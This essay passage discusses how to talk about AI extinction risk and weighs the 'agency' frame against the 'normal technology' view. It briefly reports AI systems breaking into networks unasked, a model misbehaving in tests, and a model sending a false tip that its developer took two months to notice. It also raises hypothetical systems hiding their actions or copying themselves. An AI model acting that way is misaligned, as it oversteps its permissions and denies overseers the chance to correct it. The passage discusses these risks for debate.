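### Candour and starting where listeners are

In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares urges people who fear AI, including those who work in policy, to say plainly what they believe. His main reason is that listeners take cues from a speaker's manner. He thinks speakers who sound embarrassed by the idea that AI could kill everyone invite others to find it embarrassing, and that they are easier to take seriously when they treat it as a sensible worry and mention the eminent scientists who share it. He points to the endorsements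 that respected public figures gave the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Endorsements are weak evidence because we don't know how many people declined to give one, or how those people would have received a milder book. ControlAI's success in getting British legislators to sign its statement is some evidence for Soares's view, but there was no comparison group to show whether a milder case would have done worse. No experiment seems to have varied a speaker's confidence while keeping the argument the same, although this would be easy to do with two recordings by one actor.

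Others prefer to begin with what listeners already accept. They argue that a short conversation can't close a large gap in understanding, so listeners will fill in the missing parts themselves. Someone who hears only that AI will kill everyone may imagine walking robots and conclude that the speaker is unreliable. Someone who hears that experts find advanced AI hard to control, and that some of them think it could therefore be very dangerous, also has an incomplete picture, but is more likely to listen to the rest. Extinction ranks low in message tests, which supports this approach for opening lines.

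One version of the approach begins with human motives, describing how greed and fear of falling behind will lead companies and armies to hand important work to machines they don't understand. Many people find this more believable than a machine suddenly turning against them. This account adds structural risk to the agency frame and gives listeners people to hold responsible. It is also close to what many who fear misalignment believe, so they can give it honestly.

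The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the order in which a speaker presents dangers is a separate matter from whether the speaker conceals any. The dial-test script began with jobs and data centres and still reached the possibility of AI threatening humans by itself. A speaker can do this in a few sentences:

- People already use AI to break into computer networks.
- AI systems have also broken into networks when nobody asked them to.
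- Later systems may do this on a scale that nobody can stop, and some researchers, including me, think that could kill everyone.

The real conflict arises when speakers plan never to mention the danger they fear most. Campaigners who use everyday harms to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk may have good strategic reasons for leaving that risk out, but they then depend on listeners not asking what worries them most. A safer rule is to start with the audience's existing concerns, answer that question truthfully whenever it comes up, and never deny the larger fear to win support for a smaller measure.

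### When the speaker doubts the agency frame

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that describing AI as a potential superintelligent adversary overstates the threat. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades because organizations adopt technology slowly. They say a machine that followed an instruction in a wildly literal way would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They also think the best defences against misuse usually lie outside the model. Email filters and secure software, for example, can stop a phishing attack whether a person or an AI wrote it.

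They add that fear of superintelligence can lead to harmful policies. Keeping advanced AI in a few companies' hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile, whereas spreading knowledge and strengthening defences would help against many dangers. People who fear misalignment reply that strong defences against today's attackers may fail against a system far more capable than any attacker so far.

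Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. The NCSC judged that good practice would stop nearly all the new attacks, and Claude's misbehaviour appeared in tests and did little damage, which gave Anthropic a chance to change its training. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect both findings. But the AI Security Institute's models went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about eight months, and software that is slow to reach ordinary businesses can still cause trouble inside the company that builds it before customers adopt it.

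Much of the disagreement is about whether people will notice and correct failures while they are still small. In the Philadelphia case, a spam filter stopped the false tip at once, but Anthropic took more than two months to find out that its model had sent it. The delay did no harm because the model had only filled in a form. A system capable of hiding its actions or copying itself to other computers could do a great deal of harm in two months, and defenders of the agency frame think companies are on course to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary monitoring and caution to prevent that outcome.
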